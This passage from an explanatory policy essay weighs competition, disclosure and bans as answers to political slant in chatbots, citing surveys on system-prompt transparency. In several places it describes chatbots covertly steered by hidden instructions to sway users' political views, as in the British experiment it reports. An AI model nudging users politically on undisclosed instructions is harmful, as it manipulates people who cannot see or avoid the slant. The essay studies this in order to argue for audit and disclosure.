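Competition may be the best protection against an obvious slant, because people who dislike Grok can use ChatGPT or Claude, and people who want a conservative chatbot can find one. It works less well against a hidden slant, which users can't avoid if they don't know about it. The Open Markets Institute, defending the California law, calls transparency a prerequisite for competition. Some people also have no choice of product. Grok's replies in public threads reach X users who never asked it anything, and people using a government chatbot have to accept the models behind it.

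Owners also have a reason not to disclose a slant. In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An owner who disclosed such instructions could lose users to a rival who did not.

In a survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations. Participants ranked biased worldviews as the greatest risk, and one was "very curious to know if ideological shaping was occurring" in answers about politics. But 73% also agreed that publishing system prompts carries security risks, and 57% agreed that it could help people misuse the system.

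Participants disagreed about what a company should show them. The full prompt was the most popular option, with 27% of choices, followed by a summary with 23%. They most often wanted to be shown this information at first use (60%), when the system is updated (55%) and whenever a user opens the settings (55%). A notice with a short summary and a link to the full prompt would suit most of them, and the link matters because a company could leave a politically slanted instruction out of its summary. About 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely.

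The sample was small, and 44% of participants used AI at least daily, so these percentages may not hold for the general public. People who say they want to see a prompt also may not read it. A log could still protect people who never open it, as long as a few journalists and researchers do.

### Disclosing a slant or banning it

A duty to disclose would allow a chatbot that favours property owners as long as users were told, while a ban on political steering would make it illegal even if everyone knew. A ban would require an official definition of neutrality and would probably fail in an American court. It would also prevent a newspaper, church or political party from openly offering a chatbot with its own point of view.

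Disclosure has support across the political spectrum. The conservative America First Policy Institute has suggested that Congress could require companies to publish the political and moral judgements that shape a system's limits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to a European law that requires political advertisements to be labelled and to name their sponsors. The law does not cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require a chatbot to disclose any political aim contained in its instructions.

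Disclosure only halved the British chatbot's effect, so it would not make a slant harmless. A company also can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed, which is a reason to have a standing survey as well.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that a disclosure depends on what the company chooses to report, and argue that disclosure should be binding and open to audit. A court could enforce such a duty by comparing the published prompt with the company's server records, without having to decide whether an answer about abortion was fair.
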